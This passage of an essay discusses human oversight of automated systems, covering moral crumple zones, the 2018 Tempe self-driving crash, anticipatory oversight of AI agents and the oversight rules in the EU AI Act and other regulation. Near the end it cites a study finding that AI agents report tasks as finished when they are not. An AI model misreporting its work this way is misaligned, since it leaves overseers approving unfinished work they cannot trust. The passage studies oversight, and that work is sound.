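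In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this problem to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board.

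Ice had blocked the Air France aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The nose then rose so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The pilots had full authority over the aircraft and more than four minutes to save it, but the warning made the right response seem wrong. Elish accepts that they should have known how to recover. She objects that American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although French investigators had also found problems with the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training.

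American law encourages a focus on the pilot. Under a long-standing federal rule, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Elish argues that automation has spread control among designers, managers and software while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. Her essay covers public perceptions of blame and leaves aside theories of legal liability.

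The prospect of blame can also distort a supervisor's decisions. If she will lose her job for letting a machine crash but hear nothing about a needless stop, she has a reason to override at the slightest doubt. If her employer counts overrides and asks her to justify each one, she has a reason to defer too often. In both cases, she gives too little weight to the machine's accuracy because she is protecting herself.

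### Testing the idea on the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Although the employee was in the car, she had the same job as a remote supervisor, watching a machine that usually operated without her help.

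According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the software to rely on the operator in such an emergency rather than brake, and had switched off the car's original automatic braking. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

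A second was far too little time for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react. At 45 mph, the car was covering about 20 metres a second and would have hit Herzberg before the driver touched the brake. But the car was about 110 metres away when the software first detected her. A driver who noticed her then and braked hard could have stopped within about 60 metres. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

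The idea of a moral crumple zone fits only partly, because the operator had the authority, the view and probably the time to act. Her lack of control came largely from her own inattention. But the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that rarely needs help. Uber had not adequately recognised that risk or developed effective countermeasures. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

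The investigators had spread responsibility across the organisation, but only the operator in the car received a criminal sentence. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison, ABC15 reports. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

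A remote assistant could end up in a similar position. The assistant in Michigan who gave the wrong answer about the school bus is easy to identify, but the companies would not tell Senator Markey even how often their staff help. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge whether an assistant's mistake came from unusual carelessness or was a normal result of the job.

### Setting the limits and keeping the power to stop

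Delegated control is a middle position between letting supervisors overrule any decision and giving them no override at all. The local system makes decisions within set limits, but people can still stop it.

Stopping a machine takes less local information than replacing its plan. The engineer on the ship can order the seabed arm to hold still without knowing whether the thread has let go, but she needs to know that before she orders it to pull. But stopping must leave the machine somewhere safe. A Mars rover can stand still, while an aircraft needs somewhere to land and a car may need to leave the lane first.

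Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this position for AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour in a research leader's correspondence. She would lose the benefit of delegating if she approved every reply, but harm could build up before she noticed it if she only reviewed general patterns now and then.

The supervisor should write what Baum and colleagues call a *normative agenda*. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. After the agent has worked for a while, she compares its record with the agenda and revises the agenda where necessary. Baum and colleagues call this *anticipatory oversight* and see it as an addition to live intervention, which the agenda's handover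 conditions trigger.

A supervisor who reviews the record can find mistakes that are not visible in any single decision. Suppose the agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full slot or a late request. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them, although supervising students is one of the leader's main duties. She might be wrong to accept this pattern even if she was right to defer to each refusal. Similarly, a driverless car could have a sound reason for each detour and still leave one neighbourhood with hardly any service.

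The method has three technical requirements. The agenda must include the reasons behind its rules so that the agent can handle exceptions. The leader must be able to check the agent's record against the agenda without reading a million entries. Her revisions must reach the agent quickly and reliably. She can test whether the agent follows the agenda at all by changing one instruction and seeing whether the behaviour that should depend on it changes too.

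### Answering without being blamed

Baum and colleagues separate being answerable from being blameworthy. A person is answerable if others may demand that she explain and justify what happened. She deserves blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse. If the agent sends a confidential draft to the wrong person and nobody could have foreseen it, the leader must still account for it, even if her agenda was sound and she reviewed the record carefully. They call this *strict moral answerability*.

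The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to respond to, and they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. On this view, the leader had an earlier opportunity when she decided what precautions to take against that kind of harm, and this is enough to make her answerable.

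If she set the agenda carelessly or skipped the reviews, she may deserve blame as well. If her agenda was reasonable but the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer for the harm. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's duty to explain does not reduce the other's. In the Tempe case, Uber would have owed a full explanation whatever the operator had done. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate question of who pays compensation.

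They also discuss several objections to their account. A company could write an impressive agenda, hold regular reviews and change nothing about how the system behaves. Their requirements make this easier to detect but do not prevent it. Luck still matters, but it now affects whether the agenda happened to cover the case that arose, rather than whether the agent happened to act well. The method takes time and attention that an unsupported supervisor may not have, and people affected by the system need enough standing and resources to challenge it.

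Handover conditions work only if the machine detects that it has met one, and Waymo's cars may not have detected that the freeway lanes they entered were closed. Some limits, such as a map that blocks the road or a physical cap on force, therefore have to work without relying on the machine's judgement.

Applying the account to vehicle fleets is also difficult. Baum and colleagues consider only one person who both sets the agenda and supervises the agent, and exclude cases where several people share oversight or the supervisor is an institution. At a robotaxi company, engineers write the limits, managers decide how many assistants to hire, and an assistant responds when the car requests help. If strict answerability fell on the assistant alone, she would again be in a moral crumple zone, because she had no part in the earlier precautions.

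The account is also an untested philosophical argument. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in AI agents, including reporting tasks as finished when they were not. A supervisor who reviewed only such reports would approve unfinished work. Baum and colleagues conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses if those uses need this kind of oversight and current systems cannot meet the account's demands.

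### What laws and official policies require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "duly monitor" their operation and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Overseers must also be able to interrupt a system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act does not require a person to approve every action. Providers must also make overseers aware that they may rely on the system too much, but the Act contains no matching provision about overriding it wrongly.

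These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, and delayed the sections that contain both articles. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope reports a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Even then, Article 14 will not directly govern most of the machines discussed so far, because the Act excludes military systems and leaves cars, aircraft and ships largely to their own safety laws.

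The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not require a person to approve each shot, so commanders could delegate control to a weapon within limits. The weapon had to stay within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it could not, it had to break off the engagement or ask for further input.

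In 2023, a working group of the International Maritime Organization agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene when necessary. The organisation planned a voluntary code for 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in 2032.

Rules for driverless cars and drones place more of the responsibility on companies. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company answerable for how a car drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The government planned to put the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under a Californian law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also requires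 companies to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an emergency message. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed making the operating company responsible for drones flown beyond the operator's sight, with staff who oversee the flights and can step in.

In aviation, the last word can depend on the situation, since pilots follow a resolution advisory from the onboard collision-avoidance system even when the controller disagrees. A law that required a human supervisor to have the final say in every case would rule out this arrangement.

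Making the company answerable gives it a reason to hire enough staff, test the software and record disagreements. It does not guarantee that a remote assistant will have the time or information she needs, and her employer can still dismiss her for a mistake. A company that treated her fairly would judge her answer by what was on her screen and how long she had to respond.

### What a supervisor who defers must still do

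A supervisor who accepts a decision she cannot check can still check the conditions under which the system makes it. Before the engineer lets the seabed arm turn the nut, she can confirm that the arm has been tested on this type of fitting, at this depth and in water this cloudy. She can also check that its force sensor reads zero when the arm is touching nothing. If it does not, the arm has lost its main advantage over her. This second check takes seconds, and she can do it without knowing whether the thread has let go.

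She should also record why she deferred, what the arm proposed, what she would have done, and what information she had and how old it was. She should write down her own choice before she learns the result, because hindsight may change her account of it. If somebody later establishes whether the nut was still threaded, the entry becomes one of the paired judgements needed to estimate how often she and the arm are each right. She can also show the entry to an inquiry. When time is short, a few preset codes and an automatic copy of her screen would capture most of this.

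After deferring, the supervisor has to watch for signs that the decision was wrong, and it helps to choose those signs beforehand. If the nut is threaded, it should rise as the arm turns it. She might allow two half turns and stop the arm if the nut has not risen, since it could be loose and merely snagged. Without such a limit, she could keep finding reasons to wait for one more turn.

The sign should come from a source other than the arm's own progress report. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing users the current state of the world alongside the machine's interpretation of it, because the machine may be wrong without detecting it. For the engineer, this could be a camera view of the nut next to the arm's estimate of the nut's height. If the two differ, she has a reason to stop the arm even though she cannot feel the thread.

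Her employer has to make these checks possible. An engineer supervising five arms cannot watch each nut for two half turns, and telling her to would only make it easier to blame her later. If her employer cannot give her the time, it should have the arm stop by itself after the second half turn and wait for her.
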